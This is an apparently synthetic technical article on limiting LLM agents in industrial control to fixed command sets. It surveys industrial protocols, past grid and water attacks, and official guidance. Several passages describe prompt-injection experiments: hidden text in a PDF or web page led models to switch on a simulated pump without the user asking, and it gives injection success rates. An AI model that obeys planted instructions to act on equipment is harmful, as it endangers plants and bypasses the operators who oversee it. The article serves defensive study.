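# Restricting LLM agents to fixed command sets in industrial control and critical infrastructure

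## How plants take commands and how injected text reaches an agent

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions. Researchers have begun to try such agents as assistants to operators of chemical plants and other industrial equipment, and some of the tools can change what the equipment does. One way to limit the danger is a fixed command set, which is a closed list of commands whose parameters each have a stated type and range and cannot contain free text. What such a list protects against depends on how a plant takes commands and how a stranger's text can steer a model.

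### From the sensor to the screen and back

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the US standards institute's reference on the subject, divides OT's basic unit, the control loop, into a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor takes a measurement, such as a temperature. The controller compares it with a setpoint, the target value to hold, and calculates a correction. The actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the correction. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer built for this job, which repeats the loop continuously without anyone watching.

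SCADA is supervisory software that sits above the PLCs, collecting readings from many controllers and sending them commands. In Stouffer and colleagues' example network, the control centre polls its field devices at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints as needed. Between polls, it listens for alarms. Operators view the readings and make changes on a screen.

Suppose an operator at a dairy wants the water in a heating tank at 65 °C instead of 60. She types 65 into a field on the screen. The SCADA server sends the PLC a short message containing the new number and the setpoint's tag (the name under which the system keeps a single value). The water is now five degrees below the setpoint, so the PLC opens the steam valve further. At the next poll the server reads a slightly higher temperature, which appears on the screen, and some minutes later the reading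 settles at 65. A tag can also hold an on/off value, and writing "true" to it may be enough to start a pump.

A wrong target is dangerous because the PLC will hold it as exactly as a correct one. Plants therefore have protections that do not depend on who sent the command. An interlock is a rule in the controller or hardware that blocks an action while a stated condition holds. For example, an interlock can keep the steam valve shut while the water is below the heating coil, regardless of the command entered on the screen. A safety instrumented system is a separate system, usually with its own sensors, logic and actuators, that brings the plant to a safe state when limits are passed. Designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from ordinary control so that a failure in one would not disable the other, but Stouffer and colleagues note that some modern versions communicate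 with the control system or share a device with it.

Both protections work the same way whether a command came from an operator, a script, an LLM agent or an intruder, which makes them valuable. But a safety instrumented system acts only on thresholds that engineers set in advance for hazards they had already identified. A pump that starts at the wrong stage of a batch may not trip anything if every level and pressure stays within its limits.

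### What a tool call looks like

When the automatic logic doesn't cover a fault, operators read alarms, procedures, diagrams and trends to decide how to reach a safe operating mode without a shutdown. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving part of that work to a model. The model suggests recovery actions, and an external validator checks each one before it reaches the equipment. In *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for chemical processes, such actions can include operating a piece of equipment, changing a supervisory setpoint, or making coordinated adjustments across several units. To be useful for this work, an agent has to process a great deal of material, much of it prose.

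The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program turns some of that text into action, and the pseudonymous security researcher veganmosfet (2025), in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, logged the whole exchange for a small home-made agent connected to an imitation SCADA system. The program first sends the model its standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and a list of tools with their names, descriptions and parameters. The model replies with a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its parameters. A call that reads a tank level looks like this:

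`{"name": "dp-get", "arguments": {"name": "SYS:TANK01.LEVEL"}}`

The program recognises the tool call, fetches the value from the SCADA system, appends it to the preceding text and sends it all back to the model, which then produces either an answer for the user or another tool call. A call that writes a value uses a different tool name and has one more parameter, the new value. In both cases the model only produces text, and the program then carries out the action, such as reading a pump's status or starting the pump.

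An LLM receives the system prompt, the tool list, the user's request and the results of earlier calls as one continuous text. Markers show where each part begins, but they are also part of the text. The model extends this text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with databases. Attackers used to slip commands to databases through web forms, and programmers cured the problem by submitting queries in a way that ensures the database engine can never treat the user's input as a command. An LLM has no such mechanism, because it predicts the next token without any internal distinction between data and instructions. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions over similar text in the data, or mark the data sections more clearly.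 David C considers these measures worthwhile but expects that they will never be a cure. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) likewise treats the separation as a matter of degree, and offers a formal definition and a way to estimate how much of it a given model has.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text into the ordinary interface. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the indirect form, in which an innocent user gives the agent a legitimate task, but an attacker has planted the text in an outside source that the agent consults during the task. The source then influences the agent despite having no authority over it.

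Indirect injection is the greater worry for a plant because only a few people are allowed to type to the agent, while it might read many documents. A supplier's data sheet, a maintenance note or an alarm's free-text description could carry a planted sentence. There is little evidence specific to industry, though. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which studies injection through industrial documents, found no earlier literature that addressed the question directly.

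### The WinCC demonstration

*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025) describes one public experiment, from July 2025, that followed the indirect route to a simulated pump. The researcher started with free software that connects an AI application to WinCC V8, a Siemens SCADA product, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving models tools. According to the software's directory listing, Glama's *WinCC V8 MCP Server*, it can read tags and alarm messages, can write to one or many tags at once, and comes with a notice that it has not been secured for production use. The researcher built a mock-up of WinCC for the software to connect to, and used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, through the Claude desktop application.

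In the scenario, an engineer uses one assistant for both SCADA work and office chores. An email arrives with an attached PDF that looks like a request for a salary review. The PDF also contains small white text on a white background, which a person will not see but the model receives. This text tells the assistant to write "true" to the main pump's tag. The engineer asks only for a summary. Claude summarized the salary request normally, but it also called the tag-writing tool, which switched the pump on.

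The application would have asked for confirmation before writing a tag, but in the scenario the engineer had grown tired of such prompts and had earlier clicked "always accept". veganmosfet found no bug in the connecting software and attributed the failure to how agents generally treat untrusted text. The attack needed only text that an outsider could insert and a tool that could act.

The experiment shows that an attack can take this route and that a request as harmless as "summarise this" is enough to start it, but it does not show that the attack would damage a real plant. The damaged machines and disrupted factory in the post are fictional. The mock-up had no pump behind it, and the post describes no interlock or safety system that might have blocked the command. The researcher tested one model with one document, reported no success rate, and published under a pseudonym on a personal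 blog.

Four months later veganmosfet tried six other models on a new mock-up, this time with the hidden text on a web page. The models ranged from a four-billion-parameter one running on a local computer to OpenAI's GPT-5, and the researcher got every one to switch the pump on, even though the writing tool's description warned that it controlled real industrial equipment. The same hidden text worked on all four open models, but GPT-4o needed a different one and GPT-5 took noticeably more effort. When the researcher asked GPT-5 afterwards why it had not sought permission, its reply contained an apology and an offer to switch the pump off. The home-made agent had no permission step, so these trials tested the models without the last barrier that a commercial application would normally add.

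Models have improved since. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest public measurement, from a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model was successfully attacked at least once. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack generally counted only if it left no trace in the agent's final answer to the user, as in the PDF case, where the engineer received a good summary. The conditions favored attackers, who could see the conversation beforehand and knew the exact action to aim for, and most models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. None of the agents ran a plant; the closest setting was home automation.

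By July 2026 the best figures were lower still. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, cites results in which attackers allowed fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test of browser agents, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust than Sol. These claims come largely from the models' developers, and Schneier, who welcomes the progress, still holds that preventing prompt injection in the general case is impossible. The veganmosfet site, which published the WinCC experiment, has since moved on to coding agents. Its index of posts, in *IT meets OT*, lists injection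 experiments that ended in code execution with Astra in September 2026 and with Claude Opus 5.5 in October.

An attack success rate of two in a hundred may be tolerable for an email assistant, but it is too high to justify giving an agent unrestricted control of a plant, where it can open valves. Anyone who can get one malicious document to the agent can usually get several to it, and in the competition the number of successful attacks kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

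### What the agent sends and what it reads

The tool in the WinCC experiment could write any value to any tag it could reach. A fixed command set replaces that with a short list of permitted commands. For the dairy, the list might contain "set the temperature of tank 1, 2 or 3 to a value between 50 and 70 °C", "start pump 2" and "stop pump 2", and commands to hold (decline to act) and to escalate (pass the decision to a person). With this list, the agent could not select tank 9, request 400 °C or write text in a comment field.

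All of this concerns what the agent can send. Restricting what it reads is a separate measure, though people often confuse the two, perhaps because "no free text" naturally describes both. A restriction on reading would keep PDFs, operators' comments and alarm descriptions away from the model and let through only data such as numbers and status codes. A plant can have either restriction without the other. An agent that reads only sensor values may still have a tool that writes to any tag, and can do harm by mistake, while one limited to listed commands may still read email attachments.

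David C thinks a design should rely more on fixed, non-LLM safeguards that limit what the system can do than on attempts to stop malicious content from reaching the model. He says designers should picture the worst case as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. He also relays a rule that links restricting actions with restricting input: while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. Under that rule, the assistant would have lost its permission to control the pump as soon as it opened a stranger's PDF.

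Such precautions may still be necessary with a fixed command set, although most of its appeal is that what the agent reads should hardly matter if it can only send safe messages. The command that started the simulated pump was a regular one, with an existing tag, a value of the correct type and no free text. A list without a pump command would have stopped it, but a useful list for that plant might have to include "start pump 2", and that list would have let the command through. If the agent's commands are restricted but its reading is not, which permitted commands can a planted sentence still bring about, with what values and when, and what would they do to the plant?

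## Fixed-form commands in industry, power, rail and air traffic

Closed lists of commands are much older than language models. Factory controllers, substations, trains and airliners all accept instructions in fixed forms, whose possible meanings the designers settled in advance. An engineer who writes a command set for an agent will usually be narrowing one of these forms. The original designers worried mostly about noisy lines, slow links, simple hardware and people mishearing each other, and much less about deliberate deception. Attackers have since sent well-formed commands to several of these systems, so there is a record of what happens when a hostile sender uses a fixed form.

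### Modbus function codes

Modbus is a protocol for reading and changing values in industrial devices. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification* (2006) describes it as the industry's de facto serial standard since 1979. The Modbus Organization's *Specifications and Implementation Guides* lists a later revision of the specification (V1.1b3), which keeps the same basic scheme.

A Modbus device presents its data as four tables, each with room for 65,536 entries. Another machine can read or write coils, which are single bits, and holding registers, which are 16-bit numbers. Discrete inputs and input registers are the read-only equivalents. A request begins with a one-byte function code that selects the action, followed by the data the action needs, usually an address and a value.

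| Function code | Action | What the request contains |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | Read coils | Starting address and a quantity from 1 to 2,000 |
| 03 | Read holding registers | Starting address and a quantity from 1 to 125 |
| 05 | Write a single coil | Address and one of two values, on or off |
| 06 | Write a single register | Address and any 16-bit number |
| 15 | Write multiple coils | Starting address and a series of on/off values |
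| 16 | Write multiple registers | Starting address and a series of 16-bit numbers |
| 43, subcode 14 | Read device identification | The level of detail wanted |

When the dairy operator raises her tank from 60 to 65 °C, the SCADA server could send code 06, the address of the setpoint's register and the number 65 (or 650, if the device counts in tenths of a degree). Modbus Organization's *An Introduction to Modbus* gives a similar example, in which a PLC changes a motor's speed by sending code 06, the address that the motor's drive reserves for speed, and a 16-bit number. Neither message marks its number as a temperature or a speed. Modbus leaves the mapping between addresses and equipment entirely to the device's vendor.

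The receiving device checks a request in a set order. It returns error 1 if it does not support the function code, error 2 if the address does not exist, and error 3 if the data are invalid. It tries to carry out the action only if all three checks pass. For a single coil, one 16-bit pattern means on, another means off, and any of the remaining 65,534 leaves the output unchanged, so a garbled value is very unlikely to start a pump.

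For a register, the same check rejects almost nothing, because code 06 accepts every number from 0 to 65,535. Modbus-IDA warns that error 3 does not indicate whether the number suits the application, since the protocol "is unaware of the significance of any particular value of any particular register". A request to heat the milk tank to 400 °C is as well formed as a request for 65 °C. To cap the temperature at 70 °C, somebody has to program the limit into the PLC or put another program in front of the PLC. Modbus therefore has typed fields but lacks the plant-specific bounds that a fixed command set for an agent would need.

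The format is this compact because early devices were small and serial lines were slow. A message can be at most 253 bytes long, excluding addressing and error checks, a limit that dates from the first serial version. One byte specifies the kind of action to perform, which also makes the software that reads the message fairly simple.

Modbus carries very little text. In reply to function code 43, subcode 14, a device returns its vendor's name, product code and version as character strings, and it may add optional ones such as a "user application name". The function is read-only. On an ordinary SCADA screen these strings are just labels, but an LLM agent that requests them receives words that somebody else chose, so the agent's designer has to consider them as input.

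"Modbus access" is also a broader permission than it sounds. Modbus reserves function codes 65 to 72 and 100 to 110 for vendors to define. On serial lines, code 08 has a subfunction that forces a device into listen-only mode, where it stops answering and ignores everything except a restart command. Technicians normally use this to take a faulty device off the line, but an agent allowed to send any valid Modbus request could use it on a device that is working properly.

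### Select before operate

Electricity companies control substations remotely, often through IEC 60870-5-104 (IEC 104), which is common in Europe, or DNP3, which is common in North America. In IEC 104, a type number identifies what a message contains, such as a measurement or a command, and an information object address identifies the item concerned. Type 46 is the "double command", which suits circuit breakers. It uses two bits for the position. Off and on differ in both bits, and the other two combinations are invalid, so a single flipped bit cannot turn "off" into "on". DNP3 arranges its messages differently, but its command for operating an output also has fixed fields for the operation, the number of repetitions and the length of each pulse.

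Opening the wrong breaker can black out a district, and closing the wrong one can energise a line that a crew is repairing. Both protocols therefore offer a procedure called select before operate, which splits a command in two:

1. The control centre sends a "select" message with the address of the breaker and the intended operation, for example "breaker 12, open".
2. The substation device checks that it has such a breaker, that it supports the operation and that it can accept the request now. If so, it reserves the breaker, starts a timer and sends the details back. The breaker has not moved.
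3. The control centre compares the reply with its original request.
4. If they match, it sends an "operate" message (IEC 104 calls this "execute") with the same address and operation.
5. The device checks the new message against the selection and the timer. If the details match and time has not run out, it operates the breaker. Otherwise it refuses.

This catches a corrupted address, a reply from the wrong device, and an operate message that arrives after a long delay. Modbus also echoes a write command, but only after the device has changed the coil, so the sender can only discover a mistake afterward and try to reverse it.

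Select before operate does much less against an intruder, because anyone who can send the first message can generally send the second. According to *Unauthorized Message* (2026), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attack methods, the malware Industroyer2 could perform the whole exchange itself. Similarly, an agent misled by a planted sentence into selecting a breaker would probably go on to operate it, and the device's accurate reply would give it no reason to stop. The two steps would obstruct a misled agent only if a person, or a program that had not read the planted sentence, had to send the second message.

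The breaker commands in both protocols have no text field, but DNP3 also defines objects for arbitrary strings and a virtual terminal that lets engineers reach a device's own text console. Maintenance work needs free text like this because people writing a command list cannot foresee every fault or every vendor's settings.

### Reading back a spoken instruction

People still give many grid instructions by telephone or radio. In the United States, COM-002, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), covers spoken instructions on the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved version 4 in 2015 in Order No. 808, *Communications Reliability Standards*. The order requires predefined communication protocols, training in them, and a yearly assessment of the protocols and how well operators follow them.

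The central rule in NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* requires the receiver of a spoken person-to-person instruction to repeat it, "not necessarily verbatim", and wait for the issuer to confirm that the repetition was correct. The issuer must give the instruction again if the repetition was wrong or the receiver asks, and must take some other action if the receiver does not answer or did not understand.

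COM-002 thus fixes the steps of the exchange but leaves the wording fairly open, which suits work where no list of commands would cover every situation. As with select before operate, the receiver should send its version of the command back to the sender before any equipment moves. Unlike the substation device, a human receiver may know that a crew is on the line and object. Allowing a paraphrase probably helps here, since a person can repeat a sentence without understanding it.

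A correct read-back proves that the receiver heard the instruction properly, but not who gave it. Snohomish PUD's *Communications*, the switching rules of a utility in Washington State, therefore also requires the system operator to speak directly to the employee in charge of the switch. Both must identify themselves and make sure they know whom they are talking to.

### Fixed and plain text in the train cab

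The European Train Control System (ETCS) sends a train its movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a given point. An onboard computer supervises the train's speed and displays the information the driver needs. Because trains cross borders, the driver may not share a language with the people who configured the trackside equipment. ETCS therefore has a packet for fixed text messages, which contains a code for a sentence already stored on the train, and the screen can show that sentence in the driver's language. A separate packet holds plain text, which the screen shows as the trackside equipment sent it. The onboard computer can therefore use the packet type to distinguish an entry in a closed list from arbitrary characters before it reads the content.

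Much of what a train driver needs to know is sent as structured data rather than text. The ERTMS Users Group's *Overall ETCS* (2024), a guideline for engineers, recommends this for "track conditions" such as a place to sound the horn. Drivers then receive the information uniformly, and a suitably configured train can carry out some of the operations automatically. Conditions that are not expected to change should be sent with the movement authority, so that a new route comes with a matching set. Those that may change, such as a warning that a level crossing has not reached its protected state, can be sent separately.

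A fixed format can still overload the person reading it. The planning area of the train driver's display shows at most three track conditions or announcements at once, and ETCS cannot rank them by priority. If more than three coincide, the line's engineers have to deal with the conflict in advance.

ETCS also offers several fixed ways to stop a train or shorten its authority, including an unconditional emergency stop, a conditional one, and a temporary speed restriction of 0 km/h. The conditional stop includes a stopping point, and a train that has already passed that point ignores the order, so part of the check on whether the command still makes sense is built into the command itself.

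Text messages remain useful for situations that the structured data do not cover, and some carry authority. ERTMS Users Group includes a procedure for sending European Instruction 7 by text message. European Instructions are numbered standard orders that give a driver permissions or restrictions outside normal signalling. When such an order arrives as text, its effect depends largely on the driver reading it, understanding it and knowing from training what follows from it.

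Railway rules also specify what a driver's answer confirms. The *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) from the EU's railway agency, ERA, defines an acknowledgement as confirmation that an entity has received information. A driver's acknowledgement also confirms that he has taken the information into account. For one symbol, "Track Ahead Free", the driver also confirms that the track is free. ERA's *Other procedures (OTH)* allows this only if he can ascertain that the track is free for the whole stretch between the front of the train and the next signal or marker.

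The driver's confirmation is about as restricted as a command can be, but it improves safety only if it is true. An agent could have a similar command, such as "confirm tank 2 empty". A format checker would accept the command whether the tank was empty or full, so a sentence planted in the agent's input could make it send a harmless-looking but false status message that other people or machines then act on.

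### Numbered messages between controllers and pilots

Controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC) lets air traffic controllers and pilots exchange written messages instead of speaking over a crowded radio channel. Controllers can send clearances for altitude, route and speed, and pilots can answer, make requests and report. Most of these messages are numbered elements with slots. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, which sets rules for domestic flights, allows control instructions to be sent only as these elements.

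One downlink message (DM), sent from the aircraft to the ground, is DM80, which reads "DEVIATING (deviation offset) (direction) OF ROUTE". The pilot supplies a distance or number of degrees and a direction, and cannot alter the rest. The FAA table gives DM80 a high alert attribute and marks it "N", meaning that it needs no operational response. Other downlink messages are marked "Y", meaning that they require a response, and any message a controller can send counts as a valid one. The format therefore specifies which messages need a response as well as how they are worded, so software on either side can track which ones are still unanswered.

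Such a scheme works only if both ends have the same list. The message DM80 belongs to FANS 1/A, an older set of data-link equipment found on many long-haul aircraft, and has no counterpart in the European-style set called ATN B1. Even a message that exists in two versions may work differently in each. Most emergency messages need no response under FANS 1/A but need one under the international standard, so the FAA tells controllers to use other means to acknowledge those from FANS 1/A aircraft. A plant that updates an agent's command list without updating the program that receives the commands could create a similar mismatch.

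The designers fixed the wording because spoken clearances are easy to mishear, especially between people with different first languages, and because an aircraft's computer can load a structured clearance directly. They also kept a free-text element, which, according to IMIBO's *Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, is for information that does not conform to the defined formats. This probably includes weather and unusual requests.

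The FAA's operating rules forbid controllers to use free text for control instructions or for any message that requires an acknowledgement from the aircraft. A controller could still type "descend to 8,000 feet" as free text, but sending it would break the rules. This arrangement depends on trained people at both ends. An LLM that received the same text could not be relied on to treat it only as information.

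CPDLC also checks the sender's authority, separately from the wording of the message. Only one ground facility at a time can be an aircraft's current data authority. If any other facility sends a CPDLC message, the aircraft's system automatically replies with DM63, "NOT CURRENT DATA AUTHORITY", which FAA (2023) defines as a rejection of the message. Even a correctly worded clearance is therefore rejected if it comes from the wrong control centre. The check works only if the aircraft's system correctly identifies the sender, which the DM63 rule alone does not ensure.

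If the link service fails or shuts down, the FAA's rules also require controllers to announce it by voice, ask pilots not to send requests, and settle every open message with each aircraft by voice. Otherwise a pilot and a controller might disagree about whether a half-finished clearance was in force.

### Attacks made of valid commands

MITRE ATT&CK defines an unauthorized command message as one that makes equipment act outside its intended function, or "without the logical preconditions to trigger their expected function". The definition does not require the message to be malformed. In one of MITRE's examples, intruders set off tornado sirens across Dallas when there was no tornado, and the sirens responded to the command as designed.

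The best-known case occurred in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. A group that security researchers call Sandworm took control of operators' workstations at electricity distribution companies and used the network management software to send commands to open circuit breakers in substations. According to the US government, the attack hit three companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers, most of them for several hours. Any grid operator's command list has to include opening a breaker, and these commands came from the machines that normally sent them, so the substations had little basis for rejecting them. The main missing protection was control of remote access to the workstations. A limit on how many breakers one workstation could open in a short time might also have reduced the damage.

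A year later, on 17 December 2016, part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour. The attackers had automated the work with malware called Industroyer, which the security company ESET analysed publicly in 2017. It could form messages in several grid protocols, including IEC 104, so the attackers no longer needed an operator's screen. Industroyer sent commands to remote terminal units, the substation devices that relay readings and carry out orders, and changed the state of the equipment. The units acted on correctly formed messages without proof of who had sent them. The published standard, which lets equipment from different manufacturers work together, also contained what the attackers needed to write the malware.

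Ukraine faced two further attacks of this kind in 2022. In April, Industroyer2 was set to connect directly to particular substation devices and switch off a prepared list of addresses with IEC 104's type 46 command. Ukrainian authorities and ESET reported that defenders had averted a blackout. The October attack went through the utility's own control software, MicroSCADA. According to MITRE ATT&CK, Sandworm used MicroSCADA's scripting interface to specify a set of instructions, including commands to substation devices. The security company Mandiant later reported that this caused an outage on 10 October, during a wave of missile strikes. The missing protection was a restriction on who could run scripts on the MicroSCADA server. Authenticating the sender would not have protected the substations, because the commands came from the genuine control system.

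The industrial security company Dragos reported in July 2024 that attackers had used malware it named FrostyGoop to disrupt a municipal heating company in Lviv that January. More than 600 apartment buildings went without proper heating for almost two days in sub-zero weather. FrostyGoop sent Modbus messages to the company's heating controllers, and essentially all it could do was read and write holding registers. Traditional Modbus has no way to check who is sending a message. Dragos also found that the company had not adequately separated the parts of its network, so attackers who got in through a router could reach the controllers.

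Many Polish trains brake automatically when they receive a certain sequence of tones over the railway's analogue radio, a function known as radio-stop. On 25 and 26 August 2023, somebody broadcast the sequence near Szczecin, in north-west Poland, and stopped about 20 trains. The signal had no encryption or authentication, so anyone with a suitable transmitter could produce it. The railway reported delays and no danger to passengers.

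Radio-stop is about as small as a command set can be, with one command, no parameters and an action that is usually safe, but it still allowed a stranger to disrupt a region's traffic. There is a case for leaving an emergency stop open to anyone, because a railway worker who sees an obstacle should not have to find a password. The same trade-off applies to any "stop" command that an agent is always allowed to use. A planted instruction could trigger it repeatedly, and in some processes an abrupt stop itself causes damage.

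The newest case in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue is a 2026 campaign against water systems, which MITRE attributes to CyberAv3ngers, a group that the US government has linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. MITRE reports that the attackers sent unauthorized commands to multiple victims' controllers with the manufacturers' own programming and maintenance software, from Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric and Siemens. The entry gives no physical effect, so it does not show how much harm the campaign did. Engineers use such software to load and change a controller's program, which makes it more powerful than an operator's screen. If a controller accepts connections from this software on any machine, an attacker can still use it to bypass a short list of commands on the SCADA side.

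In the Triton attack, discovered in 2017, intruders sent unauthorized commands to a plant's Triconex safety controllers. Operators who rely on a safety instrumented system as the last barrier behind an agent therefore need to know who can send messages to that system.

### The sender and the sender's authority

Authentication would have blocked some of these commands. The Modbus Organization now publishes a secure version of its protocol that wraps messages in TLS, the encryption that websites use. The client and server each present a digital certificate, and the receiver can detect messages altered in transit. For older equipment that cannot do this, MITRE ATT&CK recommends adding an in-line device or a virtual private network. Such measures could have stopped an unknown machine from writing to the heating controllers in Lviv, unless the attackers had also stolen a certificate.

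They would have done little in the two Ukrainian attacks that went through genuine control systems. A command message does not show whether the person at the workstation is really the operator, or whether she has a reason to open thirty breakers. To detect unauthorized commands, MITRE accordingly advises comparing each command with the list of approved sources, the maintenance schedule, the record of approved changes and the actions that operators have acknowledged. It also suggests filters that pass only permitted protocol commands, but warns that an imprecise filter will block valid messages.

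An LLM agent that has followed a planted instruction resembles the hijacked workstation of 2015 more than the unknown machine in Lviv, because it runs on an approved computer, has a genuine certificate and sends correctly formed commands. If an email prompts it to send "start pump 2", authentication will confirm that the agent sent the command but won't reveal the email's role. The plant's owner therefore has to decide separately how much authority the agent should have, including which commands it may send without a person's consent.

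## Deciding what the agent may do alone

Before anyone writes a command list, the plant's owner has to decide how much authority the agent will have. The agent could read plant data and report on it, advise an operator who makes every change, propose commands for a person to approve, or send commands on its own within limits. An agent that only reads or advises needs no command set because it needs no way to send commands to the equipment. If the agent can act alone, and text planted in its input leads it to send a command that passes the automatic checks, no person will review that command before it reaches the equipment.

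### Three levels of authority

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for judging the actions that language models recommend in industrial plants, distinguishes three levels of autonomy. An advisory model may explain a situation, recommend checks and suggest calling someone, but may not issue an executable instruction. If the procedure's preconditions hold, a supervised model may propose bounded corrections for a person to approve. A constrained autonomous model may propose actions within a predefined grammar and operating envelope, subject to hard limits on safety and authority.

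The grammar is in effect a fixed command set, and the envelope is the conditions under which the agent may use it. At the dairy, the grammar might include "set tank 2 to a value between 50 and 70 °C", while the envelope might permit that command only when the tank is full and its temperature sensor is working. As at the supervised level, the model only proposes commands, but here a program accepts or refuses them instead of a person.

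The agent's authority can also change during a shift. Misra and colleagues let it shrink when sensor data degrade, when the plant enters an abnormal state or when site policy requires it, but a request from the model can never increase it. If the dairy's sensor fails, the agent might need approval for adjustments to tank 2 that it had been making alone. The current level of authority has to be stored in a program that the model cannot change, because otherwise a prompt injection describing a false emergency could raise it.

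In one of the framework's test cases, set in a distillation column, the model lacks the authority to make the direct fix, so the correct response is to escalate. Misra and colleagues count verifying, holding and escalating as proper actions, so a model that misreads a fault but stops and calls an operator can do better than one that names the fault correctly and then exceeds its role. Their white paper contains no results from actual models, and they warn that passing the benchmark does not authorize deployment. The three levels are useful vocabulary, but the paper contains no evidence that the autonomous level is safe.

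### What the security agencies advise

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, including Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), take a much more cautious position in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Because an LLM can invent a plausible but false reading or explanation, they conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). They use "safety" to mean physical safety, so this presumably covers decisions such as whether to bypass an interlock or restart a reactor after a trip.

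The agencies use softer wording for ordinary control. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI systems may be too slow for the strict timing that some processes need. When an AI system influences control directly, a problem can also grow before operators notice it, so the agencies want a person to step in when triggered by a threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state. They also want a mechanism that returns the process to conventional automation or manual control if the AI system fails.

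CISA and its partners also encourage owners to push data out of the OT network to the AI system, so that the AI system has no standing access to the network. If the transfer is strictly one-way, the agent cannot send commands. It can recommend a temperature of 65 °C, but an operator has to enter it. Any agent above the advisory level needs a path into the network, which an intruder might also use, so the owner should be able to say what benefit justifies that path.

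The agencies' example of how to monitor an AI system involves a passive one, a predictive maintenance system that has read-only access to OT data and only recommends when to take equipment out of service. A separate algorithm flags unusual predictions. The agencies suggest feeding recommendations from passive systems into the existing change management process. They say LLMs are now typically found even further from the equipment, on business networks.

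In May 2026, six of the same bodies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which deals specifically with LLM agents. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and no agent should take a high-impact action without it. Organisations should sort actions by their possible impact, how likely they are to go wrong and whether they can be reversed. They can then give the agent more independence in stages, and reduce it after failures.

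The May guidance addresses critical infrastructure operators, among others, but it focuses on agents in IT environments and refers readers to the December document for governing AI in OT. Neither document specifies which actions count as low-risk in a plant. A small setpoint change that an operator can undo within minutes might qualify, but opening a breaker that feeds a district would not.

The requester's authority matters as well as the agent's, as one scenario in the May guidance shows. An insider asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and, in the same sentence, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it does both, although the insider has no right to delete logs. A plant agent that takes requests from cleaners, contractors and shift supervisors would need to check which of them may ask for a pump to start.

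ASD's ACSC and its partners also suggest having several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, and adding a human approver for high-stakes ones. Joint approval may protect against prompt injection less than it seems to, because agents that read the same poisoned document could all be misled by it. A second checker protects more if it decides from different data, such as the sensor readings alone.

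*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note from April, outlines a planned US profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October three US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for and handling incidents with rogue agents. These practices suggest that plant owners need a rehearsed way to withdraw an agent's authority before they grant it.

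Older sector rules also affect the choice. For example, the read-back rule for the US high-voltage grid would still apply if an agent drafted a switching instruction and an operator gave it by telephone, but not if the agent sent the command directly to the substation.

### Agents that change machine settings

People who build agents that can act on their own justify them mainly by convenience and speed. Touch screens on factory machines often have deep menus, which take time to navigate and training to learn. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart et al., 2026) argues that power grids need faster decisions than traditional approaches can deliver, because equipment is ageing and small energy sources are spreading. Some autonomy can also be defended on safety grounds, since an operator who has to approve every trivial correction has less attention for the serious ones.

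*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which operators control a machine by talking to it. The model can read a variable, write a new value or adjust the existing one, such as lowering it by 10%. It does this through OPC UA, a communication standard that lets software read and change a machine's typed variables. Ordinary code does the arithmetic, so the model only has to choose the right tool and fill in the parameters.

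The researchers first tried this on a Siemens PLC with four variables: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. They gave 50 commands to each of five models and counted a command as correct only if every affected variable ended at the right value. Three versions of GPT-5 got 48 or 49 right, and two open-weight models got 45 each.

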